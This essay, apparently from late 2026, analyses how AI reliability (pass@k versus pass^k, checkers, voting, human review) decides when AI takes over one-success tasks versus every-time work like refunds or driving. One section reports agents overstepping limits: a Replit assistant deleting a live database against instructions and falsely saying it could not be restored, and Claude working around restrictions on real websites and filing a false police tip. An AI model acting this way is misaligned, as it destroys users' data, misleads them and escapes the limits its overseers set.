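The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's unaided success rate. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

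The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, seems the most serious. METR designs its tasks to have clear instructions and a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that nobody can fix, or to confirm a hypothesis that turns out to be false. If 15% of delegated tasks failed for reasons like these, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to average 80%. If the share were above 20%, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks affect a 50% horizon much less, so they make AI look especially weak at high reliability.

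Allowing for impossible tasks doesn't make OpenAI's agents reliable enough for every-time work. But these tasks could account for a large part of the 33-fold gap, and a human colleague would fail at them too. The fairest comparison would be to give people the same sample of delegated tasks and measure their success rate. Without that, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from unreliability.

### Work that requires judgment

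METR's update also found weaker performance on work where success is hard to check. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered clearly useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results fit the explanation that reinforcement learning works best with quick and accurate feedback. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. For such work, the 3.6-month doubling time could be far too optimistic, in which case calculations based on it would understate the delay.

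However, a task can require judgment without having to be done right every time. Choosing a research direction, for example, is often closer to a one-success task. Processing refunds requires much less judgment but far more consistency, and it is easier to simulate for training. Some one-success tasks may therefore take longer to automate than some every-time tasks, contrary to the usual prediction.

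### Which success rates do forecasters use?

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, used 80% success for its main curve of AI progress in software. Requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the date for any given task length by only about two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months. The delay is shorter on *AI 2027*'s own curve, where each doubling is faster than the last. Requiring 99% would have added about another year and a half at a steady four-month pace.

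The assumed acceleration mattered more. A commenter replying to tdo noted that the curve in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the turn of the year, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Its 80% horizon was therefore probably between one and two hours, roughly one or two doublings short of the scenario's four.

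For a forecast about AI research, an 80% success rate is a defensible threshold because researchers can run tests, compare several attempts and throw away the bad ones. *AI 2027*'s curve doesn't measure automated accounting, so it would be a mistake to read the same forecast as a date for that.

Forecasts at 50% success have sometimes been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative, and by November GPT-6 Astra was finishing tasks of about a working week, near the top of her range. But whether AI could do a day's work in early 2026 depended on how reliably it had to succeed. Cotra reports that of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 (74%) at least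 some of the time and only four (21%) reliably.

Forecasts for the wider labour market point to a longer delay. An April 2026 study of text-based tasks from many occupations projects average success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 if recent trends continue, with near-perfect success some years later. AI would then become reliable at much office work in the 2030s. At the pace of improvement on METR's software tasks, going from 80% to 99.9% success on tasks of a fixed length would take about two and a half years, so the two approaches could agree on how long this improvement takes but disagree on when it starts. The 2029 forecast is an average over tasks, so an employer could begin much earlier with the tasks that AI already gets right every time.

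## When can many attempts be turned into one usable result?

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. With her 5% model, the mathematician's 59 attempts will probably include a valid proof, but without a way to check them, a proof she picks at random is still valid only 5% of the time.

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that pass@k makes weak systems look better than they are. A twenty-sided die has a pass@100 of 99.4% if rolling a 20 counts as success. People who use agents consider one that works once in ten tries to be junk, and they often need several steps in a row to work, so Brooker thinks pass^k is usually the better measure. He makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. The reliable evaluator seems to be the important condition, because models can also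 complete very large tasks when the results are easy to check.

### What an imperfect checker does

Suppose the mathematician's checker accepts every valid proof and 5% of invalid ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces 50 valid proofs and 950 invalid ones. The checker accepts all 50 valid proofs and about 48 invalid ones, so only about half of the accepted proofs are valid. If it accepted only 0.1% of invalid proofs, it would accept about one, and 98% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

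In general, if p is the success rate per attempt and f is the share of bad attempts that the checker wrongly accepts, the share of accepted results that are right is p/(p + (1 − p) × f):

| Model's success rate | Checker accepts 5% of bad attempts | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

How good a checker needs to be depends on the model it checks. When the model rarely succeeds, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers has to be far below the model's success rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs an extremely strict checker, but even a sloppy one is enough to make a fairly reliable model much more reliable.

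With the 5% checker, 59 attempts still include a valid proof 95% of the time, but the mathematician ends up with a valid one only 51% of the time. Even a million attempts would not improve on that 51%.

Whether 51% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong result does. If 51% of the accepted results are right, using them is worthwhile only if a wrong one does no more harm than a right one does good. If 98% are right, the harm from a wrong one can be about 50 times the good from a right one.

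Wrong rejections usually matter less than wrong acceptances. If the stricter checker also rejected half of the valid proofs, the mathematician would need about twice as many attempts, and 96% of the accepted proofs would be valid instead of 98%.

### The ceiling in practice

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling for programming. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. They accepted the solutions that passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check which of those worked. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

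Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. Many of these models had a lower success rate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o had with one.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong but accepted solution a penalty, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

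Extra attempts can do harm because models solve the easy problems within a few tries. Later attempts then go mostly to hard problems, where a wrong solution is more likely to pass the check before a correct one does. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and a problem yields only one accepted answer in 50 attempts, that answer has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers confirmed that errors were more common on problems that had needed more attempts.

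These results don't apply to a proof checker, which accepts no invalid proofs. Even in programming, much of the effect came from a minority of problems with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues also had no data on how much harm a wrong solution does in real use, so the best number of attempts could be much higher where mistakes do little harm.

A later study, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the HumanEval tests more often, at 31% for GPT-4o against 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This and the earlier finding seem to conflict but can both be true, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then 97% of its passing programs are right, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Even so, a checker's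 error rate measured on an old model may be much too low for a new, stronger one.

### When there are no tests

Many tasks have no tests, so users rely on votes or on other models as judges. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that Llama 3 8B gave the right answer at least once on 98% of problems when it had thousands of attempts, but its most common answer was right on only about 43%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate after a checker has picked one answer.

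Adding more judges often fails to close the gap. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93% to 96% for right answers, but also from 51% to 53% for wrong ones, so users gained nothing. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

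*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes a method that instead combines the scores of many weak checkers. When Iyengar tested it, the method picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions it picked a right answer for about 43%, fewer than a single judge did. A checker that works in one field may not work in another, and the only way to find out is to test it on answers that people have already marked.

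Models can also write their own checkers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, wrote checkers that accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. Those rates would be poor for someone searching for a rare success, because if 5% of attempts were right, only about 40% of the accepted ones would be right.

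Most wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, Astra's checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup. Astra's own test solutions left out the same lookup. With a checker like that, no number of attempts would produce an accepted result. Yin and colleagues suggest confirming that a checker accepts at least one correct solution, then trying it on other valid ones.

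### Very large tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that models can complete some enormous software tasks because checking the work takes few resources. For software tasks that need no new ideas and can be checked easily with few resources, he estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. By March 2026, he thought the horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years.

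Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests and then keep improving its program until they pass. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. In his trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, with one to two hours of his guidance at the start, though the code was poor and had bugs. He judged the factor of 20 from a few demonstrations and did not measure it.

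When tasks are easy to check, developers can train models on them, and the models can check their own work when they later do those tasks. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. He sees a big drop in ability from tasks that a model can check itself to tasks that only its developers can check during training, and a smaller drop from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, training on simulated refunds will help the shop's agent less than the shop might hope, because the agent can't check a real refund the way it can test a program.

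His forecast also implies an unusually wide gap between occasional and reliable success. He expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon only hours or days. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is nine times the 90% horizon, whereas a working year is about 250 times as long as a working day. So checking may bring one-success tasks forward by much more than it brings forward reliable performance on the same kind of work.

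One reply to Greenblatt is that these tasks are also easy to split up. Suppose a company wants a copy of an existing program and has a full set of tests. It could hire hundreds of programmers for a few days each, and have each one pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves and fix that one thing. None would need to understand the whole project. On this view, models are doing a very large number of tasks that take a few days or less, rather than one task that takes years.

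Greenblatt accepts that this may be part of the explanation. If it is, work that a company couldn't hand to a crowd of newcomers would get much less of the benefit, even if the final result were easy to check. The explanation would also fit METR's finding that models still do poorly on work that depends on judgment.

The set of checkable tasks may grow, however. The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that a task may look uncheckable partly because of the weaknesses of today's models. A model that can judge research proposals well could draft many and choose among them.

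### Checking inside an every-time task

Checking and retrying can also make an every-time task reliable. Suppose the shop's model handles 90% of refunds correctly, and a perfect checker reviews each attempt before any money moves. The model gets up to three attempts per refund. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so 99.9% of refunds go out correctly. The remaining 0.1% do no damage, because the shop knows which ones they are and can give them to a clerk.

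The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad refunds, about 994 out of 1,000 refunds are right, five or six are wrong and one goes to the clerk. Without the checker, 100 would be wrong. The same checker was nearly useless for the mathematician, whose model succeeds only 5% of the time.

Checking and retrying help even more in long chains of steps. If each step of a 20-step refund succeeds 99% of the time, the whole refund succeeds 82% of the time. With a perfect check and up to three attempts at each step, that rises to 99.998%.

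Agents already handle some of their own errors without a separate checker. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in teams of AI agents, found that the agent that made the error repaired it almost immediately in 20% of cases and worked around it in another 14%.

Retrying fixes only the failures that someone or something detects. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, ran a small pilot in which agents worked out the sales tax on 40 invented transactions. In every set-up, the agents recovered when Santos made a tool time out or go offline, but their accuracy fell when he inserted a single false record in the correct format. Nothing prompted a retry because the false record looked like any other.

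### A million steps without an error

Voting can sometimes replace a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would usually make a mistake within the first thousand or so.

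The system asks for one move at a time. Each request to the model, the small GPT-4.1 mini, contains only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system then:

1. collects several independent answers for the same move;
2. throws away any that are too long or in the wrong format, since these often come from a confused chain of reasoning;
3. counts the rest as votes and accepts a move once it is three votes ahead of every other.

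If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At a p of 99.9%, a margin of three leaves about one error in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. Even at a p of 90%, a margin of eight would give about a 98% chance of a perfect run. The real run made no mistakes. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the extra computation stays modest.

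This is the best demonstration so far that unreliable steps can be combined into a reliable result, but the task suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. That was true here because the model rarely repeated an error on the same step. When it answered 10,000 sample steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times.

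Voting can fail when attempts share the same errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step-by-step voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves, but the model o4-mini never completed it. The model was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

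Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate to 76% by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, so that it could detect moves that led to trouble. They also found that different models tend to get different moves wrong, so combining votes from several models might work better.

In the shop, voting would correct occasional mistakes but not those the model makes because it consistently misreads a rule. Few real jobs come with a correct strategy and a list of tiny steps, though some routine office work comes close.

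### People as checkers

Human review is the most common way to check work that has no good automatic test, and it is often stricter than the tests that do exist. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of public software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, because they were badly written, broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

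People are also inconsistent checkers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. METR allowed for this in its estimate of one half. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after comments, so the study probably understates how useful they are to someone who works with them.

Reviewing the AI's work takes time. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes, reviewing the AI's version takes r minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person does the job herself whenever the AI fails, the average time is r + (1 − p) × T, so the AI saves time only if p > r/T. The same condition applies if she instead keeps requesting new attempts until one succeeds, as long as the attempts are independent.

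| Job | Time to do it | Time to review it | Success rate needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a piece of code | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 17% |
| Processing a refund | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 75% |

These times are invented, but they show why AI became useful to programmers so early. At a success rate of 50%, the programmer finishes an hour's work in 40 minutes. The clerk would lose time at that rate, and even at 90% he would save only 15% of his time.

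A programmer who rejects a coding assistant's bad suggestion loses only a few minutes, so writing code is close to a one-success task when she checks the output. Without her, the same model has to be right nearly every time. This helps explain why coding assistants spread before agents that work unattended.

Time-horizon curves give a rough estimate of the delay between a useful assistant and an unattended agent. If an assistant is worth using at 20% success, the agent needs 99%, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the agent arrives 26 to 31 months after the assistant for tasks of the same length.

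Actual savings are often smaller than the formula suggests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that reviewers had to repair before anyone could use it, because it lacked tests or was poorly formatted. In another METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers were slower with AI than without it. Reviewers also miss mistakes. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, 1% of the work is still wrong after review.

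Review also limits how much AI can speed up a job. Even if the programmer's model never failed, she would still spend ten minutes reviewing each hour's worth of code, so she could work at most six times as fast. Employers can get a larger speedup only by reviewing less, which is safe only with a more reliable model or a better automatic checker. As models improve, employers will face more pressure to stop checking, perhaps before the models are reliable enough.

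### When neither approach works

Retrying is impossible if a failed attempt can't be undone. A company can often avoid this problem by separating the decision from the action. It can hold a payment until a check is complete, or test a change on a copy of the database. This is much harder with driving, because a car has to act within a fraction of a second and can't undo a turn into traffic.

Neither retries nor votes fix errors that every attempt makes. Suppose the shop's model always misapplies a rule that covers 8% of refunds and handles 98% of the others correctly. Its average is still about 90%, but three checked attempts raise that only to 92%, not to the 99.9% expected if errors were independent. A sound checker sends the other 8% to a clerk, but if the checker is a model that misapplies the rule in the same way, they go out to customers.

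Trying a different model is of limited help because models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B mostly failed on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Of 500 real software problems in a standard benchmark, 26 remained unsolved after 175 agent systems had tried them.

Slow feedback is a problem even for one-success tasks, such as the search for a new drug. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the drug candidates an AI generates would work in patients, and that a quick laboratory test passes every good candidate but also 1% of the bad ones. Only about 9% of the candidates that pass would work. The test would cut the average number of clinical trials needed to find a working drug from 1,000 to 11, but each trial could still take years.

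## Have beneficial uses arrived in the predicted order?

Beneficial uses have mostly arrived in the predicted order so far. By December 2026, AI had solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics, where one good proof is enough, but no model could do Epoch AI's office work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Driverless taxis, which have to be safe on every trip, became a large service only about ten years after a convincing demonstration. But the tasks AI took over first were also unusually easy to specify and check, which may explain the order better than their tolerance for failure does.

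### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models.

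The best data on failures come from OpenAI, which released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. Its model had tried about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. A 6% success rate would be useless to a shop, but in mathematics it produced what may be the biggest single day in the subject's history.

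OpenAI hasn't published how many attempts the model made at each problem, so the chance of success per attempt is unknown. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Some results took far more work. OpenAI had earlier used swarms of 10,000 agents, and its agents needed 88 hours for one major problem, according to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*

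Leaving out the failures makes such results look cheaper than they are. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions for ten results in August 2026 at about $2,000, or $200 each. But a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If so, and if failures cost as much as successes, the real cost was at least $4,000 per solution.

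A single attempt takes little of a mathematician's time. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes pasting a problem into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Checking the result can take much longer. Lean, a proof checker, had verified 42% of OpenAI's October results, but people had to read the rest. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. These mistakes wasted some readers' time and did little other harm.

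Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, even though a single counterexample disproves a conjecture and is often easy to check. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

These discoveries have had little practical benefit yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results (Aaronson, 2026). He expects useful applications once people understand the ideas, which he says is how mathematics has usually helped other fields. Early success at one-success tasks therefore doesn't guarantee an early effect on the economy.

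### Ciphers, video games and proteins

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped people solve most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

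Nobody has counted the failed attempts, but a success is usually obvious because the text becomes readable. In the simplest ciphers, where each letter always stands for the same other letter, about 30 letters of text are usually enough to rule out every key except the right one. Very short ciphers are harder to check because several keys may produce something that makes sense.

Hobbyists have also used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. 404 Media reported in October that a website for this hobby was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because software can automatically compare the result with the original game. Every part must eventually match, but an agent can retry each one until it does. There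 is no overall count of attempts here either.

According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in the laboratory. This 11% success rate is useful because the laboratory test identifies which designs attach. But attaching to a target is only an early step toward a medicine.

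News reports exaggerate the difference between one-success and every-time tasks. People announce a solved cipher and forget the ones AI couldn't solve, whereas the news covers a taxi company's failures but not its uneventful trips. A fixed list of problems avoids this. Epoch AI keeps a set of 50 open mathematical problems and counts one as solved by AI only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. In August 2026, before OpenAI's larger release, the count was three.

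### Office and freelance work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six AI models could do the work of Epoch's staff. It gave them 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models got one attempt at each task and no human help.

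The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because they would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November, Epoch tested six models, including two new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard expected of an employee.

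These trials support the forecast less than they seem to. With one attempt per task, they can't measure consistency, and many of the failures look like poor judgment rather than inconsistency. Fable 5.1, for example, crammed too much information into a chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's clean style. An editor could ask for ten charts and use the best, so making a chart would be close to a one-success task if any of the ten were good.

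An earlier Epoch test included a real every-time task. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), agents tried to copy a finished article into the newsletter service Substack. One agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't press it, but the researcher had to watch in case it did.

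AI has improved quickly at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, with over 6,000 hours of professional work in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent passes a project only if its work is good enough for a client who commissioned a professional. These are the best results over time:

| Date | Best result |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
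| July 2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July result, which Claude Fable 5 achieved. Anthropic reported the November result for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months, doubling every 2.7 months. If that continued, the best agent would reach 90% around September 2027 and 99% in mid-2028. But part of the rise came from better agent software, and a few badly specified projects could keep the score below 99% indefinitely.

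A client can benefit long before then. The average project takes a professional about 25 hours. If the client needs one hour to review the result, an agent saves time on average once its success rate exceeds 1/25, or 4%. Freelance work is therefore close to a one-success task for a client who can judge the result quickly and has time to hire someone else if the agent fails.

Whether AI can do office work also depends on how good the work must be. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which late-2025 models did "minimally sufficient" work on about 65% of tasks. When the standard was "superior" work, their success rate never exceeded 50%.

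Customer service is a clearer example of work that needs dependability, and AI has only partly taken it over. The best AI agents still fail too many simulated requests to run a refunds desk alone. But Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs already sees AI weighing on customer-service jobs. A company can have AI answer simple questions and pass refunds and complaints to staff, so it may need fewer people well before AI can do the whole job.

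### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the longest-running example of the delay between a working demonstration and a dependable service. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, according to an NBC News report quoted by Human Progress. Karpathy had his perfect ride around 2014. Waymo opened a small driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and California regulators fully approved driverless taxis in San Francisco in August 2023.

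Driverless taxi use grew slowly at first and then very fast. Driverless taxis in California carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, but for nearly five million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in about ten US cities in March 2026. That autumn, Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new service area in five cities.

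A small driverless taxi service arrived about six years after Karpathy's ride, and a large one arrived after ten to twelve. Most cities still have none.

Waymo's cars are now much safer than human drivers. In February, Waymo (2026) reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. By September the cars had driven 270 million miles, and Waymo (2026) estimated that they had prevented 841 injury crashes.

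The estimate of one prevented injury crash per 320,000 miles implies that human drivers in the same places have at least one such crash over that distance, or at least one per 64,000 five-mile trips. A taxi that only matched a rate of one in 64,000 would need to complete 99.998% of those trips without injuring anyone, which is far more reliable than most office tasks require.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. US drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, so even Waymo's 270 million miles are a small sample for comparing deaths.

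Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise started a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 but took its cars off the streets after its handling of an accident in late 2023. It resumed in some places the next year with human safety drivers. For an every-time service, one accident can outweigh thousands of successful trips, especially if the company responds badly.

Driverless cars may be a poor guide to the delay for other work. Waymo had to develop sensors, buy vehicles and get permission from regulators, and for much of that time it lacked today's general-purpose models. An AI that processes refunds needs none of that hardware, and its owner can supply it to thousands of shops at once. So driverless cars are good evidence that the last few nines of reliability can take years, but only weak evidence that they will take ten years in an office.

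### Agents that got the job too early

Companies sometimes deploy AI before it is dependable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI assistant. After he told it to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones to reduce the harm from similar mistakes.

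Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more recent cases. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

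In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, but nobody detected and reported the mistake for about two months. A shop can similarly fail to notice bad refunds when no customer complains.

Better consistency might not have prevented these accidents. An agent that works around every restriction can get a perfect pass^k score if the benchmark checks only whether it finished the task. Every-time work also requires an agent to stop when it lacks permission.

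Neither case provides an error rate, because nobody has published how many similar tasks the agents completed without trouble. But they show that the date a company starts using an agent is a bad measure of when the agent became dependable. A forecaster who relies on deployments will set the date when agents could do every-time tasks reliably too early, though waiting for accidents to stop may set it too late.

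### How fast occasional success can become regular

The strongest evidence against a long delay is that some models now succeed almost every time at tasks that are difficult for experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each, and other physicists much longer. One problem is to calculate the Page time of a particular kind of black hole, the time at which the entropy of its radiation stops rising. An agent has to adapt published equations from five dimensions to four and then solve them numerically.

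Each agent attempted every problem once with access to the web and once without. An automatic check compared the final numbers with the experts' answers. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost under $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. No model solved the one problem Astra missed, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve.

Several of Astra's answers at first looked wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. On some of these problems, trusting the expert over the model would have introduced an error, so 100% accuracy is often the wrong standard.

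Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it, and all 46 were among the 49. It therefore solved 92% of the problems both times, which gives a rough idea of its consistency, although the study wasn't designed to measure that. The conditions differed, so this isn't a proper pass^2, but it is far above what the same model achieves on many business tasks. Because there were only 50 problems, a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100% could have produced the 49 successes.

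The video game *Slay the Spire* provides better evidence of how quickly models improved, because Chandra and colleagues tested only recent models. In the game, a player builds a deck of cards and fights through a long series of battles, and the events differ from one run to the next. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%.

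Models must have gone from below 50% to 98% success in six months or less, much faster than METR's curve would suggest. On that curve, going from 50% to 98% on a fixed task would take 5.6 doublings of the time horizon, or about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. But high reliability on an easy version of a task doesn't mean that models will soon be reliable on the hard version. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won only 17% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

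Epoch also had to remove a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. AI can therefore become reliable enough to be given an ordinary office task while it still can't do the rest of the job.

None of these examples gets close to the reliability of a good driver. A 98% success rate would mean 20 mistakes in 1,000 refunds. But the examples support the weak claim for tasks where 95% or 98% is enough, and they suggest that the delay can be months when developers can specify and check the task well.

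### What else could explain the order?

The tasks that came first have several things in common. In mathematics, ciphers and game reconstruction, failures cost little, success is easy to recognise, and the goal is clear from the start. To find out which of these matters most, it helps to look at tasks that have some of these features but not others:

| Task | Do failures cost little? | Is success easy to check? | Situation in late 2026 |
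|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | Yes | Yes | 98% success for the best agent |
| Choosing physics problems | Yes | No | Agents still need experts |
| Designing a good chart | Yes, if an editor reviews it | Only by human judgment | Below Epoch's standard |
| Driving a taxi | No | Mostly | Large service in some cities |

A physicist loses only a few minutes on a bad idea for a research problem, so tolerance for failure would predict early success at both physics tasks. Yet Chandra and colleagues say that agents tend to propose uninteresting problems and are bad at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. They report no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics, though agents had already solved major problems in mathematics. These observations come from experience rather than measurement, but they suggest that being able to specify a task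 and check the results matters more than tolerance for failure alone.

Models are easier to train and use on tasks whose results are easy to check. This may explain why a model can become very reliable at *Slay the Spire* while remaining poor at chart design, and why some uses that tolerate failure have arrived later than expected.

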